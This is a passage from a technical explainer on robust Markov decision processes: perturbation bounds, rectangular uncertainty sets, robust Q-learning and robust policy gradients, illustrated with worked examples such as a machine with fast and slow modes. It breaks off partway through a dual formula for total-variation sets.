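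TV is the better measure when the value function changes sharply between nearby states but model errors are rare. For a robot at the top of a staircase, moving one centimetre can change the value as much as moving one metre, so the value function's Lipschitz constant L is very large. If the simulator misplaces the robot only once in a thousand steps, the TV error is 0.001 and the span bound is still useful.

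### Models built from samples

Suppose engineers record n of the robot's stopping errors and build a simulator that replays them at random. If the true errors vary continuously, a new one has probability zero of exactly matching a recorded one. The total variation distance between the simulator's distribution and the true one is therefore 1, however much data the engineers collect. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, make the same point about any model that rounds a continuous state to a finite grid.

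The Wasserstein distance does shrink as more errors are recorded, because the recorded errors get closer to every error that can occur. For example, if 100 evenly spaced values replace a uniform distribution on an interval, the distance is 1/400 of the interval's length.

This convergence is slow in high dimensions. For d ≥ 3, the distance between a distribution and n samples from it typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving the distance takes 64 times as much data when d = 6. Zhou and colleagues therefore also state their bounds in terms of the error in the expected value of one function, the optimal value function. The average of a fixed function over n samples has an error of order 1/√n in any dimension, so halving the error takes only four times as much data. Under additional smoothness conditions, they obtain this faster rate for the transfer loss when the engineers know the dynamics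 and must learn only the noise distribution.

Only the true optimal value function stays fixed as the data change. The lecture notes *Model approximation* show that measuring the error at this function, instead of at the nominal value function, adds a factor of 1/(1−γ) to the transfer bound. Zhou and colleagues add a version of the bound that averages the errors at the two functions and avoids the extra factor.

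The Wasserstein bound also extends to the long-run average reward. If the states form a compact set, such as the track, and L stays bounded as γ approaches 1, the optimal average changes by at most L·W, and the transfer loss is at most twice that. For the original robot, L approaches 1/(1−0.5) = 2, so the optimal average changes by at most 0.02. The robot settles two centimetres from the charger, and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.98.

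### When the sensors are also uncertain

In a partially observed problem, the agent sees only a signal, such as a noisy position reading. The model then also includes an observation channel, which gives the probability of each signal in each state and can itself be wrong. The agent acts on its belief, the distribution over states given the signals so far. Beliefs evolve like the states of an ordinary MDP, so Demirci and colleagues apply the Wasserstein bounds to them.

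To do so, they need to know how far errors in the two parts of the model can move the next belief. Let D be the largest distance between two states, W the Wasserstein error of the transition kernel and δ_O the TV error of the channel. Suppose the signal distributions at two states at distance d are within TV distance ℓ·d. The Wasserstein error in the distribution of the next belief is then at most

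$$W + 3D\,(\ell\,W + \delta_O).$$

(Demirci and colleagues measure total variation on a scale from 0 to 2; the constants here are for a scale from 0 to 1.) Multiplying by γ/(1−γ) and by the Lipschitz constant of the value function over beliefs gives a bound on the change in the optimal value.

The channel error must still be measured in TV. Demirci and colleagues show why with an example in which the hidden state is 0 or 1 and never changes. The true sensor returns a uniform random number between 0 and 1, whatever the state. The model divides that range into n thin strips and assumes that state 0 produces numbers only in the even strips and state 1 only in the odd ones. The Wasserstein distance between the two channels is at most 1/n, yet the modelled sensor identifies the state exactly while the real one gives no information about it. If an agent earns 1 per step for naming the state correctly,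 and both states are equally likely, its expected discounted return at γ = 0.9 is 10 under the model but only 5 in the true environment.

Small errors in the dynamics can have the same effect if the sensor has a sharp threshold. Suppose an object lands at either 0 or 0.5, and the sensor lights up at positions of 0.5 or more, so its signal reveals where the object landed. In a model that places the second landing point at 0.499, the sensor never lights up and its signal carries no information. The condition on ℓ rules out such sensors.

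*Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) reports that a policy's performance can fail to approach the optimum even when the model's kernels converge to the true ones in TV. Performance is guaranteed to approach the optimum if the kernels also converge along every convergent sequence of states and actions (continuous convergence). The explicit bounds avoid this problem by using the largest error over all states.

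An agent with a wrong model usually computes its beliefs with that model too, so every update adds a new error. Demirci and colleagues show that the total error stays bounded if an update with the true model shrinks the distance between two beliefs by a factor κ < 1 on average. If each update with the wrong model adds an error of at most η, the long-run average belief error is at most η/(1−κ). The effect of a wrong starting belief fades over time, so it doesn't change the long-run average cost.

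Their sufficient condition for this is hard to meet. When L_P < 1, they show that κ is at most L_P(1 + 3ℓD), which for the robot is 0.5(1 + 3ℓ). If the position reading has Gaussian noise, this bound is below 1 only when the noise's standard deviation exceeds 1.2 metres, which is longer than the one-metre track. Accurate sensors therefore fail the condition, even though a perfect sensor would make the problem an ordinary MDP again, where the robot's bound is exact. This means that for precise sensors, the limitation comes at least partly from the proof technique.

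### Training a model on the errors that matter

Value-aware model learning chooses the model with the smallest error in the expected next value, $|\sum_{s'}(P - P')(s'|s,a)\,V(s')|$, rather than the one that best predicts the next state. Suppose the robot's camera also shows a flickering lamp that has no effect on rewards or movement. A value-aware model with limited capacity can ignore the lamp and use that capacity to predict the robot's position.

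The engineers need V to train the model, but the nominal optimal value function depends on that model, and they are still trying to find the true one. Suppose they start with a guess for V that gives working and failed machines the same value. Every failure probability, including zero, then fits equally well. If the learner settles on zero and the true probability is 0.1, the operator runs the machine fast and loses the same 0.74 as before.

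With more than two states, a model can produce the right value function from the wrong transition probabilities. In the parcel example, the true probability of early delivery is 0.05 and the true expected value is 5.85. A model with probabilities of 0.97 for on-time delivery, 0.03 for loss and zero for early delivery gives the same expected value. If a new contract raises the value of early delivery from 8 to 12, the true expected value rises to 6.05, but the model's stays at 5.85.

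One remedy is to train the model against every value function that might be relevant. If the engineers know only that the slope of V is at most L, the largest possible value-aware error is L times the Wasserstein distance, by the duality between that distance and functions of limited slope. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is about this link. The guarantee no longer depends on a guess for V, but the model again has to predict details that may not affect the actual value function.

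Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. A small set of functions lets the learner use a simpler model. Each function that isn't a combination of those already in the set adds a constraint, and when the sets contain all policies and all functions, only models with the true rewards and the true transition kernel are value equivalent to the environment.

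## How does a perturbation bound become a worst-case planning problem?

Engineers who can't make a model accurate enough can still look for a policy that does well when the model is wrong. Finding it requires a separate worst case for each policy, but the perturbation bounds allow the same loss for every policy. At γ = 0.9, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a TV error of 0.1 to lower a policy's value by up to 4.74. Subtracting 4.74 from the nominal values of the machine's two modes leaves 5.26 for fast and 1.26 for slow, so fast mode still ranks higher. But if only fast mode can fail, slow mode keeps its nominal value of 6 even in the worst case and is the better choice.

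Iyengar (2005) and, in the same year, Nilim and El Ghaoui made this worst case the objective of planning. Their robust MDP has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of kernels in place of a single kernel. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst kernel in the set, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest robust value:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P'\in\,\mathcal{U}}\;V^{\pi}_{P'}(s_0).$$

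We can picture this as a game in which the planner announces a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel that gives that policy the lowest value. The adversary is only a mathematical device, and the real environment need not be hostile. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973.

### The robust Bellman equation

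Assume that each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of possible rows, and that the adversary can combine rows from these sets freely. This assumption is rectangularity. (In a rectangle, too, each coordinate can take any value in its range, whatever the other one is.)

Suppose we know the robust values $V_n$ with n steps left and want them with n+1 steps left. The row that the adversary picks now doesn't restrict its later choices, and the later rows don't affect the current transition. So the adversary can do as much damage as possible from each next state, which leaves the values $V_n$, and pick the current row with the lowest average of those values. The planner takes the action with the best result:

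$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_n(s')\Big].$$

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the report version of the later paper, proves that this recursion gives the exact robust value and that the planner does not need to randomize or keep a record of the past.

With an infinite horizon, the robust Bellman update is still a γ-contraction, because the worst-case expected values of two value functions differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, and discounting multiplies this bound by γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single fixed point, the optimal robust value function.

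Suppose the set contains every model in which fast mode fails with probability at most 0.1 and slow mode never fails. The adversary always picks 0.1. If v is the current guess for the value of a working machine, each update at γ = 0.9 compares 1 + 0.81v for fast mode with 0.6 + 0.9v for slow mode. Starting from 0, the first nine updates choose fast mode. The guess is then above 4.44, so slow mode becomes the better choice, and the values converge to 6. Fast mode is therefore better for an operator with fewer than ten steps left.

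Most of the extra computation goes into solving the inner minimum. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, robust value iteration needed about 150 iterations, as many as ordinary value iteration, but took a little under twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took almost five times as long as ordinary value iteration. Iyengar calls these results preliminary.

The recursion lets the adversary pick a new row each time the process returns to a state, but many real errors are fixed. The machine, for example, may have a single unknown failure probability. Iyengar shows that this difference doesn't matter if the policy always behaves the same way in the same state. The adversary then faces the same next-state values at every visit, so the same row is the worst each time.

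Grand-Clément's notes show that memory can't improve the worst-case guarantee under this form of rectangularity, even when the kernel is fixed. Iyengar concluded that policies without memory are not optimal in that case, since a policy with memory could try to learn the kernel. But even an operator who knew that fast mode fails with probability 0.1 could earn only 6. Trying fast mode for one step would lower the guarantee to 5.86, although further testing could increase the operator's earnings if the machine turned out to be safe.

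### Why the recursion needs independent rows

Suppose the machine alternates between day and night shifts of one step each. A fault makes fast mode fail with probability 0.1 per step, either only during day shifts or only during night shifts, and the operator doesn't know which. Always running fast is worth 6.68 if the fault affects the shift the machine starts in and 7.01 if it affects the other, so its robust value is the lower of the two, 6.68.

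The recursion gives a lower figure because it uses the daytime fault to value day steps and the night-time fault to value night steps, although no kernel in the set has both faults. Always running fast then seems to be worth only 5.26, so the planner chooses slow mode, which has a guaranteed value of 6.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the difficulty as a lack of contractive Bellman operators for non-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément explains more exactly that the operator exists and is a contraction, but its fixed point is the robust value for a rectangular set that contains the original one. This fixed point is still a valid lower bound on the robust value for the original set, but it can be too low and can favour the wrong policy.

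Grand-Clément also proves a converse. If the recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution, then the uncertainty set must be a product over states once we add all mixtures of its kernels. The proof sets γ = 0 and chooses rewards for which the recursion is right only if the same kernel is worst at every state. Only product sets contain such a kernel for all rewards. The recursion can still give the right answer for a particular problem with a set that lacks this structure.

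Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be intractable. A proof in the notes uses n towns joined by one-way roads, where the agent makes no choices and earns 1 at each visit to its home town. The adversary sets the probability that the agent takes each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must sum to 1, and so must those of the roads into it, so the adversary cannot choose each row of the transition matrix independently.

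The adversary minimises the reward by delaying the return home as long as possible, but the constraints limit the average return time to n steps. The value reaches its lower limit of 1/(1−γⁿ) only if some route visits every town exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always works. The adversary's set is convex here, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the same point about finding the best policy.

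The best policy for a general set of models may also need to depend on past states and actions, a result that Grand-Clément credits to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

### The worst case for a single row

With a rectangular set, the adversary handles each row separately by finding the distribution in $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ with the lowest average next-state value. If the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the nominal average is 7.4.

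With a contamination of 0.1, the adversary controls a tenth of the probability and puts all of it on the worst state. The probabilities become 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19, and the average falls to 0.9 × 7.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.66. In general, the worst case is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') + \varepsilon \min_{s'} V(s').$$

In a TV ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can also choose which states lose probability. It moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, so the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the average falls to 6.4. Contamination lowers the average less because it takes probability from all three states, including the worst one, in proportion to their original probabilities.

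If the radius exceeds the probability of the best state, the TV adversary also takes probability from the next best state. At radius 0.6, it takes 0.5 from the state worth 10 and 0.1 from the state worth 6, which leaves an average of 1.8.

A dual formula gives the same answers without a search over distributions. For a TV ball of radius ρ around p, the lowest average is

$$\max_{\min V \,\le\, \alpha \,\le\, \max V}\Big[\sum_{s'} p(s')\min\{V(s'),\alpha\} \;-\; \rho\,(\alpha - \min V)\Big].$$

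Here α is a cap on the values. Every cap gives a valid lower bound, because capping the values can't raise an average, and moving a share ρ of the probability lowers the capped average by at most ρ times the span of the capped values, α − min V. The bound is exact when α is the value of the last state from which the adversary takes probability.

At ρ = 0.1, a cap of 10 gives 7.4 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.4, while a cap of 6 gives only 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8, so the maximum is 6.4. At ρ = 0.6, the cap of 10 gives 1.4 and the cap of 6 gives 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8, which is again the right answer. The expression is piecewise linear in α, so the planner only has to try the values of V as caps. Iyengar shows that sorting those values takes most of the computing time. (The formula stated in his lemma lacks a term and would give 7.4 at ρ = 0.1, but the dual expression derived within the proof includes it.)

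Averaging transition rows also affects the TV and contamination worst cases differently. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely rows, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. With a TV radius of 0.5, the rows' worst-case values are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Averaging the rows first gives a worst-case value of 0. Contamination of 0.5 gives 0.25 in either order, because its worst case is linear in the nominal row.

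### Events that the nominal model calls impossible

Iyengar also studied sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because they arise naturally as confidence regions for transition probabilities estimated from data. The set contains every distribution q for which

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{s'} q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')} \;\le\; t,$$

where p is the nominal row. As long as the radius t is not so large that the adversary can move everything to the worst states, the worst case has the form

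$$q(s') \;\propto\; p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda},$$

with a smaller λ for a larger radius. The adversary thus multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for worse states.

For the row above, a radius of 0.0494 is just large enough to include the TV adversary's choice of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The worst distribution in the KL ball is about 0.376, 0.435 and 0.189, with an average of 6.37. The KL adversary lowers the average slightly more than the TV adversary by also moving some probability to the middle state.

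Multiplying a nominal probability of 0 by any factor leaves it at 0. If q gave such a state any probability, the logarithm in the KL divergence would be infinite, so no ball of finite radius can contain q. The machine's nominal row for fast mode puts all its probability on "working", so the KL ball around it contains only that row. An operator who plans with this ball expects 10 from fast mode and is as exposed to failures as one who does no robust planning.

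The KL ball also excludes any accident missing from the historical records, whatever the confidence level, because the accident's estimated probability is 0. Contamination sets include such accidents, and so do TV balls that range over all distributions on the state space, as Wang specifies.

Reversing the divergence to D(p‖q) would allow transitions that have zero probability in the nominal model. A row with failure probability 0.1 would then be at a distance of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 from the machine's nominal row. But the reversed ball can't include a row that gives zero probability to any outcome possible under the nominal model.

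Alternatively, the planner can give each conceivable failure a small nominal probability before building the ball, but the radius must then be fairly large. For example, raising a failure probability from 0.001 to 0.1 requires a KL radius of 0.37, more than seven times the radius used for the row above.

### Contaminating every row equally

Suppose the set allows the same contamination ε in every row and lets the adversary send the process to any state. Inserting the worst case into the robust Bellman equation gives

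$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big] + \gamma\varepsilon\min_{s'} V(s').$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it can't change which action is best. Let U be the optimal value function of the nominal model with discount factor γ(1−ε). Substitution confirms that the solution is

$$V(s) = U(s) + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\min_{s'} U(s').$$

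The robust policy is therefore the optimal policy of the nominal model with the discount factor lowered from γ to γ(1−ε). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.81 and the effective horizon falls from 10 steps to 5.26. The policy gradient that Wang and Zou derive for this set has the same discount factor, so it weights a visit at step t by γ^t(1−ε)^t.

Under uniform contamination, both of the machine's modes can fail. At ε = 0.1, fast mode is worth 1/0.19 = 5.26 and slow mode 0.6/0.19 = 3.16, so the robust policy is to run fast. If only fast mode can actually fail, this policy is worth 0.74 less than running slow, the same loss as without robust planning.

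| Uncertainty set | Robust value of fast mode | Robust value of slow mode | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of 0.1 in every row | 5.26 | 3.16 | Fast |
| TV ball of radius 0.1 around every row | 5.26 | 3.16 | Fast |
| KL ball of any radius around every row | 10 | 6 | Fast |
| Contamination of 0.1 in fast mode only | 5.26 | 6 | Slow |

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Only the set in the last row of the table reflects the operator's knowledge that the danger comes from running fast. Increasing ε doesn't correct the uniform set, because even at ε = 1 fast mode has a higher robust value (1) than slow mode (0.6).

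Uniform contamination can also make a plan riskier. Suppose the nominal model includes a failure probability of 0.1 in fast mode, so the ordinary plan is to run slow. Adding a uniform contamination of 0.1 reduces the values to 3.69 for fast mode and 3.16 for slow mode. The robust plan is to run fast, because protecting the machine is worth less if it may fail anyway.

The equivalence with a shorter horizon holds for tabular policies, which can choose the action in each state separately, so one of them is best from every state. If the policy is a small neural network, improving its behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. The constant in the formula then contains the policy's lowest value, so it differs between policies and can affect their ranking. The equivalence also fails if ε varies between rows or if the adversary can reach only some of the states.

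### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Rectangular sets let every row take its worst-case values at the same time. Iyengar warned that this assumption is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon. Planners can respond by restricting how errors combine or by no longer planning for the strict worst case.

The robust Bellman equation above assumes independence across state-action pairs, or sa-rectangularity. An s-rectangular set requires independence only across states, so the rows for different actions in one state can depend on each other. Grand-Clément and Si (2024) recount in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that later work extended the Bellman equation to these sets. Wang credits that extension to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem.

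An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much this can matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the buttons. The agent doesn't know which button is which. At γ = 0.9, the guarantee depends on what the uncertainty set allows:

- An sa-rectangular set lets both buttons lead to the bad state, so the guarantee is 0.
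- An s-rectangular set can require the buttons to have opposite effects. Choosing at random then reaches the good state half the time, for a guarantee of 2.37.
- If the set contains only the two possible wirings and the wiring never changes, the agent can press a button at random once, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. This guarantees 4.29.

With the s-rectangular set, the agent needs to choose at random, because the adversary would answer any fixed choice with the opposite wiring. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that all optimal policies may be random under s-rectangularity. Memory helps in the last case only because the set leaves out mixtures of the two wirings. If each button could also lead to either state with probability 0.5, the agent could learn nothing useful, and the guarantee would return to 2.37. Grand-Clément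 proves that a policy without memory is always good enough for convex s-rectangular sets.

Coupled sets restrict errors across states as well. Some limit the number of states in which the kernel can deviate from the nominal model, on the grounds that several rare errors are unlikely to occur together. In the day-and-night machine, the kernel can deviate in at most one state, and accounting for that limit raises the guarantee from 6 to at least 6.68. Other sets let many rows depend on a few shared factors, such as temperature or wear, and the adversary can change only those factors. Coupled sets can describe real errors more accurately, but the ordinary recursion no longer gives the exact answer. Each type of set needs its own method, and an efficient one may not exist.

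Soft-robust planning replaces the worst kernel with a weighted average over the kernels in the set. Suppose the operator thinks that fast mode either never fails or fails with probability 0.1, and considers both equally likely. The average value of always running fast is (10 + 5.26)/2 = 7.63, so the soft-robust choice is fast mode. Slow mode is better only if the operator gives the unsafe kernel more than 84% of the weight.

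If the true kernel is fixed, soft-robust planning must average values, not failure probabilities. A failure probability of 0.05 gives a value of only 6.90, because it describes a machine that is certain to be slightly unsafe rather than one that may be perfectly safe. Soft-robust planning also requires weights that the operator may have no data to support, and it gives up the guarantee.

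## How are robust policies learned, and do they hold up in tests?

Robust value iteration requires the nominal transition probabilities, but engineers with a simulator can usually only pick an action in some state and observe one sampled next state. Learning a robust policy this way seems harder than ordinary learning, because it requires estimating values under the worst kernel in the uncertainty set from samples of the nominal kernel.

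### Robust Q-learning

For contamination, samples from the nominal model are enough, because the worst case depends only on the nominal average of the next state's value and the lowest value of any state. One observed next state s′ gives an unbiased estimate of the nominal average, and the learner can read the lowest value from its own table. Robust Q-learning, which Wang and Zou proposed in 2021, combines the two. After each transition, it changes one entry of the table:

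$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)V(s') + \gamma\varepsilon \min_x V(x)\Big], \qquad V(x) = \max_b Q(x,b).$$

Here α is the learning rate. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

For the machine with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bracketed term after a fast step is 1 + 0.81 V(working), because a failed machine has value 0. The entry for fast mode converges to 5.26, the correct robust value, even though the training data contain no failures.

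This works only if the table has the right value for the failed state. Suppose the learner starts every entry at 10 and trains only on working machines. The entries for the failed state then stay at 10, and the value of a working machine also stays at 10, as if there were no contamination. The convergence theorem excludes this case by requiring regular visits to every state-action pair. As *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* restates it for a constant learning rate, the following holds with probability at least 1−6φ at every step t up to T:

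$$\|Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{(1-\kappa)^k}{1-\gamma}\,\|Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty + \frac{c\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\alpha \log\frac{|S||A|T}{\varphi}} + \tau.$$

$Q^*$ is the optimal robust action-value function, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, c is a constant, and τ is the target accuracy. The theorem divides training into blocks, and k is the number of blocks completed after a warm-up. The starting error shrinks by a factor of 1−κ per block. The middle term comes from the noise in single samples, and only a lower learning rate reduces it.

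The required number of steps grows like 1/(μ(1−γ)⁵τ²), where μ is the share of steps spent at the least visited state-action pair. This leaves out logarithmic terms and the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the expression by 100,000. The contamination level doesn't appear in the bound.

The first term also shows why a good starting table helps. *Statistical Convergence* trains BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the robust action values of a maze from a text description, and starts robust Q-learning from the prediction. In mazes of 11×11 and 13×13 squares, the error fell much faster than when learning started from a table of zeros. Preparing the model took 30,000 examples and about 20 hours per maze size, so this approach is worthwhile only for someone with many similar mazes to solve.

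The paper also estimates the remaining error from 2,000 sample mazes, using a method called conformal prediction. To get a bound that holds for all steps at once, it adds up the failure probabilities of the individual steps. With 2,000 samples, each probability must be at least 1/2,001 for the bound to be finite, so the guarantee can cover at most 2,000 steps. The plots divide the true error and the bounds by their own maxima, which makes it hard to judge how close the bounds are to the true error. The experiments use a learning rate of 0.9, but the convergence theorem requires a rate below 0.23 in any maze with 81 or more squares. None of the tests runs a learned policy in a changed maze, so they are evidence only about learning speed.

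### Why the robust value has kinks

A table with an entry for every state and action is impractical in large problems. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the policy's value fastest. A robust value may have no such direction at some θ, because the worst state can change with the policy.

Suppose a disturbance can leave the machine either permanently jammed or permanently leaking. Of the operator's two remedies, A keeps a jammed machine earning 1 per step but does nothing for a leaking one, and B does the reverse. A simple policy that can't distinguish the faults uses A with probability θ and B otherwise, so a jammed machine earns θ per step on average and a leaking one earns 1−θ. The nominal machine never has either fault and earns 1 per step.

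With γ = 0.9 and a contamination of 0.1 in every row, the robust value of a working machine is

$$5.26 + 4.74\,\min\{\theta,\, 1-\theta\}.$$

The value rises with θ at a rate of 4.74 until θ = ½, where the adversary switches from causing jams to causing leaks, and then falls at the same rate. The best policy is at this kink, where the value is 7.63. Worst-case problems often have their optimum at a kink, because improving the worst outcome tends to bring it level with the next worst. A gradient method with a fixed step size will keep jumping back and forth across the kink.

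### The two terms of the robust gradient

Wang and Zou derive a formula that equals the gradient wherever one exists, which is at almost every θ. At a kink it gives a sub-gradient, in this example the slope on one side. (They minimise costs, so their formulas have a maximum where these have a minimum.) For a process that starts in state s₀, the formula is

$$\nabla J = G(s_0) + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,G(s_\theta),$$

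where $s_\theta$ is the state with the lowest robust value under the current policy, and

$$G(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma(1-\varepsilon)\big)^t \sum_x \Pr(s_t = x \,|\, s_0 = s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a|x)\,Q(x,a).$$

The probabilities come from the nominal model and Q is the robust action-value function.

The first term covers the time before the first disturbance. Each disturbance sends the process to the worst state, and the process then follows the nominal model again until the next disturbance. The weight of the second term is the discounted number of disturbances, γε + γ²ε + … = γε/(1−γ), which is 0.9 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

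In the example, the first term is 0 because a nominal machine never needs a remedy. Training in the simulator without the second term would therefore leave θ at its starting value. If jams are the worst fault, G at the jammed state is 1/0.19 = 5.26, and the second term is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, the slope found above.

The worst kernel depends on the policy, so the learner has to find the worst state again after every step. At θ = 0.4 the worst fault is a jam. If the operator kept training against jams alone, θ would rise to 1, where the policy seems to have a value of 10. But that policy earns nothing when there is a leak, so its robust value is only 5.26, lower than the 7.16 at θ = 0.4. Holding the worst state fixed while computing a single gradient is harmless away from a kink.

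Wang and Zou report that Russel and colleagues ignored this dependence in a 2020 paper and derived a gradient with ordinary action values instead of robust ones. The difference can reverse the direction of learning. One example is the working-or-failed machine with a nominal failure probability of 0.1 in fast mode, a further contamination of 0.1 in every row, and a policy that always runs fast. The ordinary action values are 5.26 for fast and 5.34 for slow, which favours slow mode. The discounted values in the shorter-horizon form of the robust problem are 3.69 for fast and 3.59 for slow, which favours fast mode, the robust choice.

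### When a stationary policy is optimal

Gradient methods usually guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change of the parameters improves the objective. It could be far from the best policy. Wang and Zou prove that this can't happen for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for the probability of each action in each state. Their condition is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the distance from the optimum by the size of the gradient:

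$$J^* - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\min}}\;\max_{\hat\pi}\,\langle \hat\pi - \pi,\, \nabla J_\mu(\pi)\rangle.$$

Here μ is the distribution of starting states in training, and $\mu_{\min}$ is its smallest probability. The maximum is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy. If there is no such gain, the right-hand side is 0 and π is optimal.

We can derive the inequality from the robust Bellman equation. Let m be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best robust action value exceeds the policy's robust value. Since the robust update is a γ-contraction, the policy is at most m/(1−γ) below the optimum. In the state where m occurs, switching to the best action raises the objective at a rate of at least $\mu_{\min}m$, because training starts in that state with probability at least $\mu_{\min}$. Combining these two bounds gives the inequality.

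With 1,000 states and uniformly distributed starting states, the constant at γ = 0.9 is 10,000, so even a very small gradient can leave a sizeable loss. If training never starts in some state, the constant is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Under this condition, projected gradient steps converge to the global optimum with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, in which changing one weight alters the policy in many states. In the example with two remedies, the best setting of the shared parameter has a value of 7.63, while a tabular policy reaches 10 because it can learn the right remedy for each fault.

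Kinks make it hard to say how long convergence takes. Wang and Zou therefore smooth the objective by replacing the lowest value in the Bellman equation with

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma}\log\sum_x e^{-\sigma V(x)},$$

which is below the true minimum by at most log|S|/σ. The second term of the gradient then averages over all states, with the most weight on those with the lowest values. A more obvious choice would be a softmax, the average value under similar weights, but the resulting Bellman operator is no longer guaranteed to be a contraction.

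A larger σ makes the approximation more accurate but sharpens the bend at each kink, so the learner has to take smaller steps. For a target accuracy τ, σ must be of order 1/τ. A smooth objective with constant curvature needs of order 1/τ² steps, and the sharper bends add another factor of 1/τ, for a total of O(τ⁻³), or O(ε⁻³) in Wang and Zou's notation. Halving the target error therefore takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many under constant curvature. The constants are also very large. In the example with 1,000 states, the theorem's step count contains a factor of 6.4 × 10¹² before accounting for the accuracy.

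### Learning the gradient from samples

So far, the gradient assumes known robust values and visit frequencies. The actor-critic version estimates both from the nominal simulator. A critic learns the robust action values of the current policy with almost the same update as robust Q-learning, except that the next action comes from the policy instead of a maximum. The actor then estimates the two terms of the gradient from separate runs:

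- For the first term, start in an ordinary starting state and run the policy, stopping with probability 1−γ(1−ε) at each step. Use the final state to estimate G(s₀).
- For the second, do the same from the state that the critic currently rates lowest, and multiply the result by γε/(1−γ).

Engineers can build the critic and the actor from neural networks, but in large problems it becomes harder to find the lowest-rated state, which requires searching all states, and to start the simulator there. Starting from a chosen state is easier in a simulator than on a physical robot.

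The sample guarantee again covers only tabular policies. It holds with on the order of τ⁻³ policy updates and τ⁻⁴ critic samples per update, or τ⁻⁷ samples in total. Halving the target error τ therefore multiplies the total number of samples by 128.

### Tests inside the uncertainty set

Wang and Zou test the methods on Garnet problems, which are MDPs with randomly generated transitions, and on Taxi, a small grid world from OpenAI. They score each policy by its estimated worst-case value in the contamination set used for training, so the tests don't cover environments outside that set. Without contamination, the robust and ordinary gradients perform equally well. With contamination, the robust policies score higher in Taxi and in Garnet problems with 12 and 20 states. A neural-network version of the robust method also beats ordinary actor-critic in a Garnet problem with 30 states.

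On Taxi, it scores higher than robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a 2017 method that trains a second agent to choose the disturbances. The bands in the plots come from 30 repeated evaluations at each training step, not 30 independently trained policies. The tests don't measure how much the robust policies lose in the nominal environment when the contamination level is positive.

The Garnet tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In their reward scheme, one action earns 1 in the first state, another earns 1 in every other state, and all other actions earn 0. A policy that always picks the rewarded action earns 1 at every step whatever the transition probabilities, so it is optimal in both the nominal model and the worst case at every contamination level. A gap between the two methods therefore shows only that one hadn't yet found this policy, perhaps because it had little experience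 of some states. A better test would use a problem like the two-mode machine, where robust and ordinary planning can produce different policies.

### Total variation sets and large problems

One sample per update is not enough to estimate the worst case over a TV set. If a learner treats the observed next state as the whole nominal row and moves 10% of the probability from there to the worst state, the average over many samples is the contamination worst case instead of the TV one. For the earlier row with next-state values 10, 6 and 0, the learner would converge to 6.66, while the correct TV value is 6.4.

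The dual formula for a TV ball of radius ρ offers a way round this. If the lowest value is 0, it becomes

$$\max_g\Big[(1-\rho)\,g - \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max\{g - V(s'),0\}\Big],$$

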